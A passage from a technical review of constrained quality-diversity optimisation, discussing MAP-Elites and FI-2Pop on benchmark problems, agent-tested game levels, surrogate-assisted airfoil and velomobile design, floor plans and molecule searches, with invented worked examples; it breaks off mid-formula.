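Specialised methods do far better on these problems. Fioravanzo and Iacca cite εDEag, an evolutionary algorithm that also uses gradients of the constraints to find the direction in which each violation falls fastest. It found feasible solutions in every run on every problem except C12 with 30 variables. ECHT-DE, which combines four constraint-handling techniques, did so on every problem except C11 and C12.

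Even on problems where MAP-Elites always found feasible solutions, its objective values were usually several orders of magnitude worse than εDEag's. The exception was C1 with 10 variables, where the version with crossover found a better value. Results also varied widely between runs. On C14 with 10 variables and crossover, the best and worst runs both ended with feasible solutions, but their objective values were about 100,000 and 300 trillion.

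The published tables also list mean violations, but these are best ignored because many are negative, which is impossible under the stated formula. The error may also affect which infeasible runs the tables present as the median and the worst, since Fioravanzo and Iacca ranked those runs by mean violation. The shares in the table above don't depend on that ranking.

### Why the search missed feasible solutions

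Fioravanzo and Iacca suggest that MAP-Elites might need some bias towards feasibility. They cite Runarsson and Yao's work on methods that treat violations as extra objectives. Such methods can use too many evaluations on infeasible solutions because their ranking does not favour the feasible region.

When the archive's axes are constraint violations, few parents may be feasible, because MAP-Elites chooses them uniformly from the filled cells. For example, problem C16 has two inequality and two equality constraints, so only 4 of its 625 cells count as feasible. If every cell were full throughout a run with 10 variables, about 1,270 of the 198,000 offspring would have feasible parents.

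The other is the competition within a cell. A solution with a violation of 1.5 and one with a violation of 1,500 both belong in the bin above 1, and the one with the better objective value wins. A larger violation often improves the objective, so the winner may well be the solution further from feasibility. FI-MAP-Elites would keep the one closer to feasibility.

The archive keeps solutions that come close to feasibility, because a solution in a lower-violation bin can't lose its place to one in a higher bin. This helps only to the extent that mutating those solutions is more likely to produce a feasible one. Suppose an equality constraint requires one variable to equal 3, with a tolerance of 0.0001. If the parent's value is 3.01, a mutation of that variable with a standard deviation of 0.1 meets the constraint about once in 1,260 attempts. From a parent at 3.1, it does so about once in 2,070.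 The first parent is a bin closer to feasibility but less than twice as likely to produce a solution that meets the constraint, because the mutations are much larger than the bins.

With a standard deviation of 0.5, the chance falls to about one in 6,270, which fits the finding that large mutations did worse. The problem is harder when a constraint links several variables, because they must change together. Fioravanzo and Iacca make a similar point. In the equality-constrained problems that MAP-Elites sometimes solved, apart from C10, the constraints treat the variables separately, and mutation alters each variable independently.

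So the lack of bias is probably only part of the explanation. εDEag differs from MAP-Elites in its mutation and use of gradients, as well as its preference for feasible solutions. A fairer test would add a preference for feasible solutions to MAP-Elites and leave everything else unchanged, but Fioravanzo and Iacca did not run this test.

### How to read a violation map

The method was poor at finding feasible solutions, but it may still be useful for showing how much each constraint worsens the best achievable result. Suppose an engineer wants the lightest bracket that bends by no more than 5 mm under load and keeps the stress in the metal below 200 megapascals. The table shows an invented map, with the weight of the lightest bracket found in each cell.

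| | Stress within limit | Stress up to 1% over | Stress 1–5% over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bending within limit | 10.0 kg | 9.9 kg | 9.8 kg |
| Bending up to 1% over | 8.2 kg | 8.1 kg | 8.1 kg |
| Bending 1–5% over | 8.0 kg | 7.9 kg | 8.3 kg |

Only the bracket in the top left cell is feasible. Allowing 1% more stress would save 0.1 kg, while allowing 1% more bending would save 1.8 kg. The bending limit therefore keeps the bracket heavy. A saving this large might come from a design that leaves out a whole rib and bends by 5.03 mm. If the customer could accept 5.05 mm of bending, the bracket would be 18% lighter.

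The map also shows where a measurement error would matter most. If the simulation underestimates bending by 1%, it reports 4.98 mm for the bracket without the rib. That bracket then counts as feasible and replaces the 10 kg design in the top left cell because it is lighter. The same error in the stress calculation would let in a bracket only 0.1 kg lighter. An engineer with time for one careful check should therefore check the bending.

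The bottom right cell looks odd, because its bracket is heavier than the one beside it even though it breaks the stress limit by more. This can happen because each cell covers a range of violations and excludes anything smaller. To find the best weight for given tolerances $t_1$ and $t_2$, the engineer has to include all the cells with smaller violations:

$$F(t_1, t_2) = \min \{\, f(x) : v_1(x) \le t_1,\; v_2(x) \le t_2 \,\}.$$

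Here $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two violations. With a tolerance of 5% on both, the lightest bracket found weighs 7.9 kg.

A large difference between neighbouring cells can also be an accident of the search. The 10 kg bracket may be heavy because the algorithm hasn't yet found a lighter feasible one. The runs on C14 varied enough to make this a serious concern. Before renegotiating a limit, the engineer could run an ordinary optimiser twice, once with a limit of 5 mm and once with 5.05 mm, to see whether the difference persists.

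Heatmaps become harder to read as constraints are added, as Fioravanzo and Iacca concede. They draw the third and fourth axes as small grids inside each cell of the first two. Yes-or-no constraints also make poor axes, because each axis would have only two positions.

### Faults without an axis

A violation map shows only the constraints that somebody has stated. The lens system with a lens over 20 metres thick met its formal specifications, so it would be in the map's feasible corner. Without an axis for thickness, its position would not reveal the problem.

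Exploits arguably do more harm when the axes are violations than when they are ordinary features. In the bullet-hell study, for example, the risk and entropy axes put harmless levels and dangerous ones in separate cells. If violations are the only axes and all constraints are inequalities, all feasible solutions share one cell, so an exploit that takes that cell displaces the only feasible solution in the archive.

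The map is also a poor guide to large errors. It can show that underestimating bending by 1% would matter, but not whether the simulation makes that mistake. The simulator recorded the aircraft-braking controllers' enormous forces as zero, so the controllers had no recorded violation, and no cell just outside a limit would have revealed the error.

### Later work

*MAP-Elites for Constrained Optimization*, a later book chapter by Fioravanzo and Iacca, reports the same experiment and adds the full results of εDEag for comparison. It still uses the basic algorithm, with no bias towards feasibility, and includes no real design problem. The accompanying code, which Fioravanzo (2018) published under the same title, lets users set different bins for each constraint and draws maps for up to four constraints. Its last recorded update was in October 2020.

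Both versions of the study list possible improvements. One is the ε-constrained method, which treats solutions with small violations as feasible and gradually tightens the tolerance. This would direct more of the search towards feasible solutions, but probably less of it towards the outer cells, which hold the information about trade-offs. Another is to divide the space of violations into a fixed number of regions, however many constraints there are. A grid with five bins per axis would need almost 10 million cells for ten constraints, far more than the 600,000 evaluations in the longest runs.

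Theoretical work has had more success with a related kind of axis. In *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms*, Bossek and Sudholt (2023) studied problems in which the algorithm selects items from a list, up to a maximum number, such as choosing at most five of 20 possible sensor positions to cover the largest area. The archive's axis is the number of items selected. If adding an item never lowers the score and each addition contributes less as the selection grows, the algorithm efficiently finds a solution with at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score.

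*Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (2024) extends this kind of analysis to scores that only approximately have diminishing returns. The proof compares MAP-Elites with a greedy method that keeps adding the most useful item. With n possible items and one cell for each number of items, MAP-Elites picks the right parent with probability at least 1/(n + 1) and adds exactly the right item with probability at least 1/(en). With 20 sensor positions, each step therefore takes at most about 1,140 attempts on average. Choosing parents uniformly works here because one mutation can turn the best set of four sensors into a good set of five.

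Unlike a violation map, these archives have an axis that measures the quantity the constraint limits, so selections of three, four and five sensors occupy different cells even though all are feasible. Engineers could do the same for the bracket. If its axis measured bending in millimetres, the archive would keep designs that bend by 3, 4 and 5 mm in separate cells, and the engineer could choose one with some margin in case the simulation is slightly wrong.

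Other researchers have kept constraints off the axes. *Bayesian Quality-Diversity approaches for constrained optimization problems* (2023), which includes two aerospace design problems, uses features separate from the constraints and admits only feasible designs to the archive. The interactive floor-plan tool of Sfikas and colleagues keeps two archives and lets the user start steering only once the feasible one reaches 1% coverage. This favours feasible plans but gives up information about how much violating a constraint would gain. *A survey on Quality-Diversity optimization* (Qin, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) still lists constrained problems among the field's main difficulties, especially where good features are hard to define.

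## What do constraints exclude in generated game levels?

The main constraint on a generated game level is usually that a player can finish it. Researchers check this either by inspecting the layout, for instance for a path from the entrance to the exit, or by having a program play the level to see whether it wins.

### Checks on the layout

*Towards a Generic Framework for Automated Video Game Level Creation* (Sorenson and Pasquier, 2010) describes an early generator that used FI-2Pop to assemble Mario levels from blocks, pipes, holes, staircases, platforms and enemies. Each of its six kinds of constraint returned zero when met and a positive number otherwise. Three set how many elements of a type a level should have. One barred elements such as pipes and enemies from overlapping, and another required every platform to be above a hole. The sixth counted the elements with no next platform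 within jumping range, where a player could get stuck.

Feasible levels competed on a model of fun, f, that depends on how challenging the level is at each moment:

$$\frac{df}{dt} = m \cdot c(t).$$

Here c(t) is the challenge at time t, estimated from jumps and enemies, and m is either +1 or −1. Challenge adds to the fun until there has been too much of it in a given period, then reduces the fun until the player has had a quiet stretch. The two Mario levels that Sorenson and Pasquier show took 892 and 3,119 generations, each less than half an hour on a laptop.

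In a second game, similar to The Legend of Zelda, levels had to have a path from start to finish. The violation was the shortest distance between the area reachable from the start and the area reachable from the finish. A thick wall therefore counted as a larger violation than a thin one, whereas the formula in the strategy-map experiment did not account for wall thickness.

These constraints excluded uncrossable gaps and sealed-off exits, and they sometimes made the search add missing parts to a design. When Sorenson and Pasquier fixed a group of platforms by hand, the search put a hole around them, because platforms had to be above holes. Neither path check accounted for enemies, so a jump within range passed even if several enemies were at the landing point. Other constraints governed the number and placement of enemies, but only the fun score accounted for the challenge they posed. The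 published results are example levels, not tests with players.

*Interactive Constrained MAP-Elites* (Alvarez, Dahlskog and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar check in the Evolutionary Dungeon Designer, a tool that suggests rooms while a person draws a dungeon. A dungeon is feasible if the player can reach every passable tile from the first room. This is stricter than requiring a route to the exit, because it also excludes sealed-off corners. The tool marks unreachable rooms and doors in red.

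In one test with rooms of 13 by 7 tiles, the archive had five divisions for symmetry and five for the number of spatial patterns, such as corridors and chambers. Each cell could hold 25 rooms. After 2,090 generations, the best room in each cell scored 0.872 on average, and the highest score was 0.956. Exploration stagnated after about 1,000 generations whichever axes the team used. The team links this stagnation to choosing cells uniformly at random.

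The evaluation is fast enough to fill the grid of suggestions in seconds. *Intentional Computational Level Design*, by comparison, had an agent play every candidate and chose its settings so that a run would finish within 12 hours on 25 processor cores. The tasks differ, but the gap in running time explains why a tool that must respond to each edit would rely on connectivity.

A connected room can still be bad, for example if it has an enemy next to every door. Alvarez and colleagues offer an axis called leniency, which accounts for enemies, treasure and the safety of the doors, so a designer can look for gentler rooms. The designer also sees each suggestion before accepting it, so a poor one does little harm.

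A solver can also build the constraints into the generator. Bazzaz and Cooper (2025), in *Level Generation with Constrained Expressive Range*, gave a constraint-based generator tile patterns learned from example levels and had it work systematically through a grid defined by two features of the levels. They argue that ordinary quality-diversity search generates levels at random and relies on chance for good coverage. If MAP-Elites leaves a cell empty, a level that satisfies the constraints may still exist there, but a solver that searches exhaustively can in principle also prove that none does.

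Layout checks are less useful where the result depends on physics. In *Generating Angry Birds-Like Levels with Domino Effects Using Constrained Novelty Search*, Abdullah, Paliyawan and colleagues (2020) set out to generate structures that a single bird could bring down through a chain reaction. They kept feasible and infeasible populations, and counted a level as playable only if the structure was stable and one shot could complete the level. They report that their levels met both requirements and had more varied block types than those from their previous generator.

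### What a win by an agent proves

Many of the Mario studies test playability with an agent by Robin Baumgarten that won a 2009 competition. It uses A*, the same look-ahead search as the automated player in the bullet-hell study. If the agent wins, its moves prove that the level can be completed, at least in that simulator. A loss is much weaker evidence because the agent may have missed a route, so the test errs mainly by rejecting levels that can be completed.

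The agent's reputation is a poor guide to how often this happens. *Evolving Mario Levels in the Latent Space* (2018) describes its performance as super-human and uses it to determine playability. But Green, Mugrai and colleagues (2020) found in *Mario Level Generation From Mechanics Using Scene Stitching* that it won only 52% of its runs on levels from the original game, even with the underwater and castle levels excluded. A strict constraint based on a single run would have rejected those levels about half the time.

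Both descriptions can be true, because the agent can time its jumps more precisely than a person, but how well it plans depends on its computing time. It may therefore finish some levels that people can't and fail others that people find manageable.

Green and colleagues built full levels by joining short scenes from a library of 1,691. They wanted an agent playing each level to perform the same sequence of jumps, stomps and other actions as in a recorded run through an original level. They used FI-2Pop and counted a level as feasible only if the agent won a set share of repeated runs. For comparison, they also joined scenes at random, or greedily by the actions listed for each scene, and kept the levels that the agent completed when they were created. They then ran the agent 20 more times on each level.

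| Levels | Condition for inclusion | Wins in the later runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original Mario levels | none | 52% |
| Scenes joined at random | agent completed the level at creation | 10.75% |
| Scenes joined greedily | agent completed the level at creation | 25–28.5% |
| Evolved with FI-2Pop | agent won a set share of runs | 87.25–100% |

The agent had completed all the randomly joined levels, but it lost almost nine in ten of its later runs on them. A generator that tries many levels and keeps any that pass once will keep levels that passed by luck. Repeating the test removes most of these. *MarioGPT* (2023), which generates levels with a language model, ran the agent five times on each level because the result depends on available computing power, and reports that the agent could complete 88.4% of 250 levels.

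The evolved levels suited the agent very well but were less appealing in other ways. To force the right number of jumps, the search used tall walls one tile thick. One evolved level has a few floating blocks and a wall in place of the original's series of gaps and steps, which takes four jumps. This meets the stated aim exactly. The evolved levels were also more alike, scoring between 0.26 and 0.35 on a measure of differences in small tile patterns, compared with 0.72 for the original levels. Green and colleagues attribute this mostly to the scene library, whose scenes had evolved to be as simple as possible.

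The agent's behaviour can distort scores as well as constraints. In one experiment, the 2018 study that called the agent super-human used jump counts to score levels. It added an offset of 60 for incomplete levels to discourage unbeatable ones where the trapped agent jumps repeatedly. *Integrating Automated Play in Level Co-Creation* (2019) describes a tool that sends 100 agents of varying precision along a path and reports how many survive. It warns against treating this number as a measure of difficulty for humans, who play differently.

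### Scenes that require a particular move

*Intentional Computational Level Design* aims to generate short Mario scenes that a player can finish only by using a chosen mechanic, meaning an action or event such as a high jump or stomping on an enemy. This is much harder to verify than playability. One successful run shows that a scene has a solution, but to show that it requires a high jump, the test must rule out every solution without one. If the agent misses an easy route that avoids the mechanic, the scene passes when it should have failed, whereas in a playability test a missed route can make a valid scene fail.

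The team tried two ways of testing this, both with FI-2Pop. In the first, a scene was feasible if the normal agent won and a handicapped version lost. The handicapped agents could not run, could not hold the jump button for long, or could not see enemies. The score for infeasible scenes depended on how much further the normal agent got:

$$\frac{d_{\text{normal}} - d_{\text{limited}}}{d_{\text{scene}}}.$$

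If the normal agent crossed 90% of a scene and the limited one 40%, the scene scored 0.5.

In the second test, the agent had all its abilities but played with a false model of the game, in which the chosen mechanic was deadly. If it still found a way through, the scene didn't require that mechanic.

Each scene had 14 vertical slices from the original game, with flat ground on either side. The team ran every setting five times for 1,000 generations of 100 scenes, with simplicity as the objective, and played the results themselves. The false model worked for high jumps, speed, stomping and coins, and the scenes they show for these could not be won without the mechanic. The scenes for mushrooms and for killing enemies with a turtle shell could be won in other ways that the agent had missed.

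The scene meant to require running was a clearer failure. It counted as feasible only because the agent that couldn't run set off immediately and died when a flying turtle landed on it. A player can wait for the turtle to land and then walk to the end.

To reduce such errors, the team kept the lowest constraint value a scene had received in any evaluation, so a scene that passed by luck could still fail later. In the mushroom experiment, this kept the search fluctuating between no feasible scenes and scenes that scored above 0.8, because the agent kept finding solutions it had missed before. The team suggests using more exhaustive agents or more runs per scene, though both take more computing time.

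Their third method used constrained MAP-Elites and guaranteed less, because the only constraint was that the normal agent could finish the scene. Eight yes-or-no axes recorded which mechanics occurred during the agent's run, and each cell held one feasible scene and up to 20 infeasible ones. This method took half as long as the others and found scenes with anything from none to all eight mechanics. However, the axes describe only the agent's route. In one scene where all eight mechanics occurred, a player could cross along the top of the blocks without meeting an enemy.

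That may be enough for a designer who wants a scene where players can practise stomping. A designer who must be sure that players have learned to stomp before they move on needs the stronger guarantee, which an agent that misses routes can't provide.

### Unwinnable and trivial levels in Mech-Elites

In *Mech-Elites*, Charity, Green and colleagues (2020) applied the third method to four games in GVG-AI, a framework for simple two-dimensional games. They wanted the simplest playable level for each combination of mechanics, for use in tutorials. One agent, AdrianCTX, played each level to test whether it was winnable. A second agent, which did nothing, had to survive until step 70 in at least three of five runs, so that a level wouldn't kill a player who was slow to react.

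The winning agent also had to finish near step 70, neither too fast to show the mechanics nor too slow for a tutorial. If its game ended at step T, the level received

$$P = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{|T-70|+1} & \text{if the agent won,} \\[2ex] \dfrac{0.25}{|T-70|+1} & \text{if it lost.} \end{cases}$$

A level that passed the idle test was feasible if P was at least 0.1. (The published formula adds the result of the idle test to P, but the team's worked examples make sense only if the two are multiplied. With a sum, every level that passed the idle test would be feasible.)

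A win at step 75 gives 0.17, so the level is feasible. A win at step 100 gives 0.03, so the level is infeasible even though it is winnable. A loss at step 71 gives 0.125, so a level that the agent failed to win can be feasible. Charity and colleagues acknowledge both kinds of error, which occur because one number combines two requirements, winning and good timing, as a penalty combines quality with violation.

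| Game | Possible cells | Cells with any level | Cells with a feasible level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zelda | 256 | 55 | 25 |
| Solarfox | 1,024 | 52 | 10 |
| Plants | 128 | 31 | 14 |
| RealPortals | over 34 billion | 6,966 | 231 |

In Plants, the player grows plants to hold off zombies. One of the feasible levels is impossible to win because the zombies appear several tiles to the right of a villager and inevitably collide with it. The team thinks the search placed them so that the loss came at almost exactly the right time.

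That archive may contain more such levels. A player wins Plants only by surviving for 1,000 ticks. If a tick is the same as a step, a win gives a P of about 0.001, and only levels that the agent lost could be feasible. The published examples fit this reading fairly well, since in three of the four a zombie reaches its goal, which ends the game in defeat. However, the team says that a player could win the level with the most mechanics.

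In the puzzle game RealPortals, the player normally has to cross water by creating portals, and no agent in the framework's competition could reliably win it. The levels had to be winnable by the agent AdrianCTX, so the search produced levels without water, where portals are unnecessary. The feasible level with the most mechanics, 16, can be won by taking two steps to the right.

The timing rule should have excluded a level with such a short solution, but it timed the agent's route instead of the shortest one. The agent presumably wandered for about 60 steps or more, triggering mechanics, before it reached the goal. A search for the shortest solution would have excluded the level, at least where there is enough compute to run one.

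### Spaceships and their likely offspring

Gallotta and colleagues needed no agent to check their Space Engineers ships, because their hard constraints concern only how a ship is built. These constraints exclude ships with overlapping blocks or missing parts, but a ship with the right parts in awkward places would pass even if it flew badly.

The quality of feasible ships depended on how closely four proportions matched those of ships that players had shared online. Two described the ship's overall shape, one was the share of its volume that was filled, and one was the share of its blocks that had a function. Comparing ships with human designs captures some preferences that are hard to write as rules, but a ship can match all four proportions and still look odd. *Preference-Learning Emitters for Mixed-Initiative Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (2022) later added a step that builds a hull around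 the ship, and adapted the generator to learn from individual users' choices.

The learned score for infeasible ships estimates how useful each one will be as a parent. In the version that worked best, the training target was

$$u(x) = p(x) \cdot \mu(x),$$

where p(x) is the share of a ship's children that are feasible and μ(x) is their mean quality. Suppose one infeasible ship has ten children, of which four are feasible with a mean quality of 2. Another also has ten, of which two are feasible with a mean quality of 3. Their targets are 0.8 and 0.6, so the first is the better parent. This is the same as averaging over all ten children and counting infeasible ones as zero.

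Because the network predicts this number from the ship itself, it can also rate ships that have had no children yet. Before the first data arrive, all infeasible ships get the same small score, so selection among them is random. Gallotta and colleagues also tried using the best or the worst child instead of the mean. Without an archive, the best ships scored 2.94 with the best child and 2.93 with the worst, slightly less than with the mean. With the worst child, the average feasible ship also scored slightly lower than under standard FI-2Pop (2.77 against 2.79).

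Choosing parents from high-scoring cells raised the archive's quality but reduced its coverage, so the team also let a simple learning rule decide when to choose parents this way and which statistic to use. The result was a compromise between quality and coverage, with a mean score of 1.38, slightly above that of standard constrained MAP-Elites, and almost the same coverage (6.0%).

The estimate changes which infeasible ships have offspring, but not which ships count as feasible. It therefore can't exclude a ship that meets the constraints and matches the proportions but no player would want. If anything, it directs the search towards such ships sooner, because it learns from the same quality score. It also doesn't account for how many constraints a ship breaks, which Gallotta and colleagues note may matter more in other domains.

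### Games written by a language model

When a language model generates a game's rules as well as its levels, it is harder to decide what "playable" means. *Mortar* (Nasir, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o-mini to write game mechanics as short Python functions and stores them in a 13-by-13 archive, sorted by type of mechanic and code complexity. The system discards any function that crashes. An agent then tries each remaining mechanic in a small test level, and the system discards those that don't work or are trivial. *Mortar* uses this approach, known as the death penalty, to save calls to the language model.

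Surviving mechanics go into complete games. The language model writes both the map and the win condition, so a win by an agent may mean very little. For example, a game whose win condition is met on the first move would pass a simple playability test.

Nasir and colleagues therefore measured whether better players do better. They used three search agents with 100,000, 10,000 and 1,000 iterations, one agent that moved at random and one that did nothing. The five agents form ten pairs. If C pairs finish in the expected order and D in the reverse order, the game's score is

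$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{10}.$$

In a game called AllyCraft, only the random and idle agents swapped places, because taking actions could cost points. Nine of the ten pairs of agents kept the expected order, so τ is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. If all agents win at once, or none can win, they tie and τ is 0 by this formula. The measure would therefore give a low score to the RealPortals level that takes two steps to win, which a test for a single win accepts. But it works more as an objective than as a constraint, because the team counts a game as unplayable only if τ is −1, a complete reversal of the expected order.

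On average over five runs, the checks left 155 mechanics in the archive's 169 cells, but only 17% of the generated games were functional. Greedily combining the highest-scoring mechanics raised this to 18%.

Ten people then compared six of the games in three pairs. Nasir and colleagues scored each game by adding its votes for interest, novelty, fun and ease of understanding and subtracting its votes for frustration. The game with the higher τ won two pairs, by 22 to 3 and by 17 to 6. In the third, a game with a τ of 0.3 beat one with 0.6, by 16 to 10. Three pairs are too few to show how well τ predicts what people like. AllyCraft, which had the highest τ of the six, won its pair, but four of the ten people found neither game in that pair easy to understand.

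## What do constraints exclude in engineering and architectural design?

Engineering constraints usually limit physical quantities, such as the lift of a wing or the stress in a beam. Checking a game level for a path takes a fraction of a second, but simulating lift or stress can take hours, and MAP-Elites may need millions of evaluations. Engineers therefore often replace the simulator with a surrogate, a fast statistical model fitted to designs they have already simulated. A surrogate's predictions can be wrong about whether a design is feasible as well as how good it is. These errors have worse consequences than in games because a part that breaks can hurt someone, so engineers use safety margins, which keep designs some distance from the limit.

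### Airfoils with fixed lift and area

*Data-Efficient Exploration, Optimization, and Modeling of Diverse Designs through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret, 2017) combined MAP-Elites with surrogates in an algorithm called SAIL and tested it on airfoils, the cross-sections of wings. The objective was to minimize drag, but each airfoil had to have the same area as an existing one, the RAE2822, and at least as much lift. The archive was a 25 by 25 grid, with the height of the airfoil's highest point on one axis and that point's position on the other.

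The team multiplied the score by a penalty for each constraint:

$$\text{fitness}(x) = -\log C_D(x) \cdot p_{\text{lift}}(x) \cdot p_{\text{area}}(x),$$

$$p_{\text{lift}} = \begin{cases} (C_L/C_L^0)^2 & \text{if } C_L < C_L^0, \\ 1 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad p_{\text{area}} = \left(1 - \frac{|A - A^0|}{A^0}\right)^7.$$

Here $C_D$ measures drag, $C_L$ lift and A area, and the superscript 0 marks the values for the RAE2822. An airfoil with 5% too little lift keeps 90% of its score, while one whose area is off by 5% keeps 70%. The exponents 2 and 7 set how heavily each violation is penalized, in place of a penalty weight λ.

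The penalties are harsher than they look because the score uses the logarithm of drag. Suppose an airfoil with a drag term of 5 has 1% too little lift and so loses 2% of its score. If the logarithm is natural, the airfoil would need about 10% less drag to make up for the loss. But under the ordinary replacement rule, an airfoil with too little lift can still enter an empty cell.

### What the surrogates change

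SAIL uses Gaussian processes, which predict a value for each design together with a standard deviation that expresses how uncertain the prediction is. The team trained one model for drag and one for lift, and computed the area directly from the shape. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It simulates 50 airfoils and fits both models to the results.
2. MAP-Elites fills an archive using only the models. Airfoils with uncertain drag get a bonus, so the search also proposes shapes the model knows little about.
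3. The algorithm simulates ten elites from across the grid and refits the models. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has used 1,000 simulations.
4. MAP-Elites fills a final archive without the bonus.

Most designs in the final archive have never been simulated. An airfoil whose drag the model underestimates can keep its cell even if the search has found a better airfoil for that cell.

During the search, the exact lift penalty is replaced with the model's estimate of the probability that the airfoil has enough lift. The two can differ greatly. Suppose the model predicts 1% too little lift, with a standard deviation of 0.5% of the required lift. The airfoil then has a 2.3% chance of meeting the requirement, so it keeps 2.3% of its score, whereas the exact penalty for a 1% shortfall would leave it 98%. An airfoil predicted to have exactly the required lift keeps half its score.

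The search therefore favours airfoils whose predicted lift exceeds the limit, with a larger margin where the model is less certain. An airfoil with predicted lift below the limit keeps more of its score when the model is less certain. If the standard deviation in the example were 5%, the airfoil would keep 42% of its score.

The airfoil simulator was fast enough for Gaier and colleagues to check every design in the final archive. More than 90% of the drag predictions and more than 80% of the lift predictions were within 5% of the simulated values. But the drag figure refers to the logarithm of drag. With a drag term of 5 and natural logarithms, a 5% error means the drag itself could be 28% higher than predicted. Lift errors of more than 5% could affect up to about 115 of the 577 cells the team considered. They don't report how many of those airfoils had too little lift.

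The drag errors clustered in a region where the simulator often failed to converge on a valid result. More simulations would help little there, because the surrogate can't be more reliable than the data it is trained on.

Despite these errors, the surrogates were worth using. In nearly half of the cells, SAIL's design performed within 5% of the best known design. A conventional optimiser had used 11.5 million simulations across the grid to find those best designs. Plain MAP-Elites did worse than SAIL even with 100 times as many simulations.

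### Room for a rider

A follow-up, *Data-Efficient Design Exploration through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret, 2018), applied SAIL to the shells of velomobiles, which are enclosed recumbent bicycles. A smaller shell has less drag, so a search for low drag alone would leave no room for the rider. The paper made volume an axis of the archive rather than setting a minimum volume. The designer can then choose a shell that is large enough, and can change the minimum size without rerunning the search.

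Volume is only a rough measure of whether a rider fits. One of the team's two ways of describing shapes tended to produce tall, thin shells, which could have enough volume but be too narrow for the rider's shoulders. Gaier and colleagues note that flat parts of a thin shell are weak and can buckle in high winds. The search scored only drag, so it could not reject a shell for being weak, although the second axis, curvature, gives the designer some indication of weakness.

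These shells were also much harder to check than the airfoils. The team estimated that running a conventional optimiser once in each cell would take 125 days on 80 processor cores.

### Floor plans in two archives

Geometric constraints take less computation to check. The interactive floor-plan tool by Sfikas and colleagues, which uses a feasible and an infeasible archive, checks them directly, without a surrogate. Its test case was an apartment with ten spaces, including a living room of 40 m² and a toilet of 4 m². A plan was feasible if it met seven constraints. Several, including those on connected rooms, room areas and passage widths, resembled constraints in the team's earlier room study. The plan also needed all the windows in the brief. Two other constraints applied to the irregular grid from which the program builds the rooms. The grid had to be connected, and at least half of its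 cells had to lie away from its border.

The scoring was also much as before. Infeasible plans were compared on how close they were to feasibility, and feasible plans on how closely their areas matched the brief. The match for each space was the smaller of its actual and required areas divided by the larger, and a plan's score was the average over all its spaces. Sfikas and colleagues consider any plan that meets the constraints good enough, so the quality of the results depends mainly on the constraints.

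The team states the area rule for each space, but the published formula requires only an average of at least 0.6 across the spaces. If the toilet has 1 m² instead of 4 and the other nine spaces are exactly right, the average is 0.925 and the plan passes. Such plans may be rare, because a repair step tries to correct the areas after each mutation.

The second detail is that the brief lists no windows for either bedroom, so a plan is feasible even if a bedroom gets daylight only through a door or not at all.

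The constraints also allowed plans with many acute angles and awkwardly shaped rooms, although one archive axis measured how close the wall angles were to right angles.

Sfikas and colleagues compared ordinary FI-MAP-Elites with the user-steered version, using 12 simulated users and archives of 64 by 64 cells. In all 12 tests, the ordinary algorithm filled more of the feasible archive, but the best scores did not differ significantly. The team concludes that a high-scoring plan is not hard to find in this case. Neither this study nor the earlier room study included a version without the infeasible archive.

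### Valid but unstable molecules

In chemistry, checking that a molecule is valid is much easier than checking that it is stable. *Multi-Objective Evolutionary Design of Molecules with Enhanced Nonlinear Optical Properties* describes a search for molecules that could control laser light, with only validity as a constraint during mutation. If a mutation produced an invalid molecule, the program discarded it and tried again up to 20 times before choosing another type of mutation. Molecules also had to form a single piece with 5 to 30 atoms, not counting hydrogen.

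The main objective was the ratio of a useful optical response to an unwanted one. A simple evolutionary algorithm that optimised only this ratio found the molecules with the highest values, but they were so unstable that the team calls them practically worthless and writes that the objective "allows evolution to cheat". MAP-Elites optimised the same ratio but largely avoided the problem, probably because it had to fill cells for different numbers of atoms and bonds.

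The multi-objective algorithms in the study also minimised energy per atom as a measure of stability. This is a poor measure, because most of a molecule's energy comes from its separate atoms and very little from the bonds between them. An oxygen atom has an energy of about −75 hartrees (the usual unit for such calculations), a nitrogen atom about −54 and a carbon atom about −38. Minimising energy per atom therefore favours molecules with a lot of oxygen, whether or not they are stable.

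For example, one molecule that the team presents as promising has ten oxygen atoms, three nitrogen atoms and two carbon atoms, not counting hydrogen. Separate atoms in these proportions would average about −66 hartrees, close to the reported value of −65.67. The molecule also contains chains of three linked oxygen atoms, which tend to break apart easily. A constraint on this measure would not have excluded it.

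Some of the quantum calculations failed and returned impossible values, including an energy of +668,405 hartrees per atom and an optical ratio of over 70,000. The team discovered some of these values only after the experiments and removed them from the analysis, but the values could already have affected the search. In a MAP-Elites archive, no real molecule could replace one with a recorded ratio of 70,000. A constraint rejecting physically impossible values during the run would have been easy to add and would have kept out the most extreme cases.

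Surrogates can also replace physics calculations in such searches. Wolinska, Walsh and Cully (2024), in *Illuminating the property space in crystal structure prediction using Quality-Diversity algorithms*, used machine-learning models to estimate the forces between atoms and the properties of materials. Their MAP-Elites search rediscovered the known most stable form of titanium dioxide. This is reassuring, but there is no known answer to check a new crystal against.

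### How an unsafe part becomes an elite

As in the boundary argument for FI-2Pop, the best designs often lie right at a limit, where a small error can make them unsafe. One test problem in *Statistical Firefly Algorithm for Truss Topology Optimization* (2026) was to find the lightest framework of bars whose stress was at most 25 ksi (thousand pounds per square inch). The best design had a maximum stress of 25.000 ksi.

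A penalty can lead optimisers to designs that exceed the limit. *ShapeBench* (2026), a benchmark for aerodynamic design, sets the penalty for completely violating a constraint above the largest gain seen in preliminary experiments. Smaller violations get proportionally smaller penalties. This helps optimisers that need a gradual slope to follow, but a design can still gain more from a slight violation than it loses to the penalty.

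In an invented example, an engineer wants the lightest bracket whose stress is at most 250 megapascals (MPa). A surrogate predicts the stress with a standard deviation of 10 MPa, and three designs compete for the same cell of the feasible archive.

| Design | Weight | Predicted stress | Actual stress | Chance of meeting the limit, according to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.80 kg | 244 MPa | 263 MPa | 73% |
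| B | 1.90 kg | 238 MPa | 241 MPa | 88% |
| C | 2.00 kg | 226 MPa | 230 MPa | 99% |

The last column uses the formula from *On Bayesian Search for the Feasible Space Under Computationally Expensive Constraints* (2020):

$$P(\text{feasible}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{t - \mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

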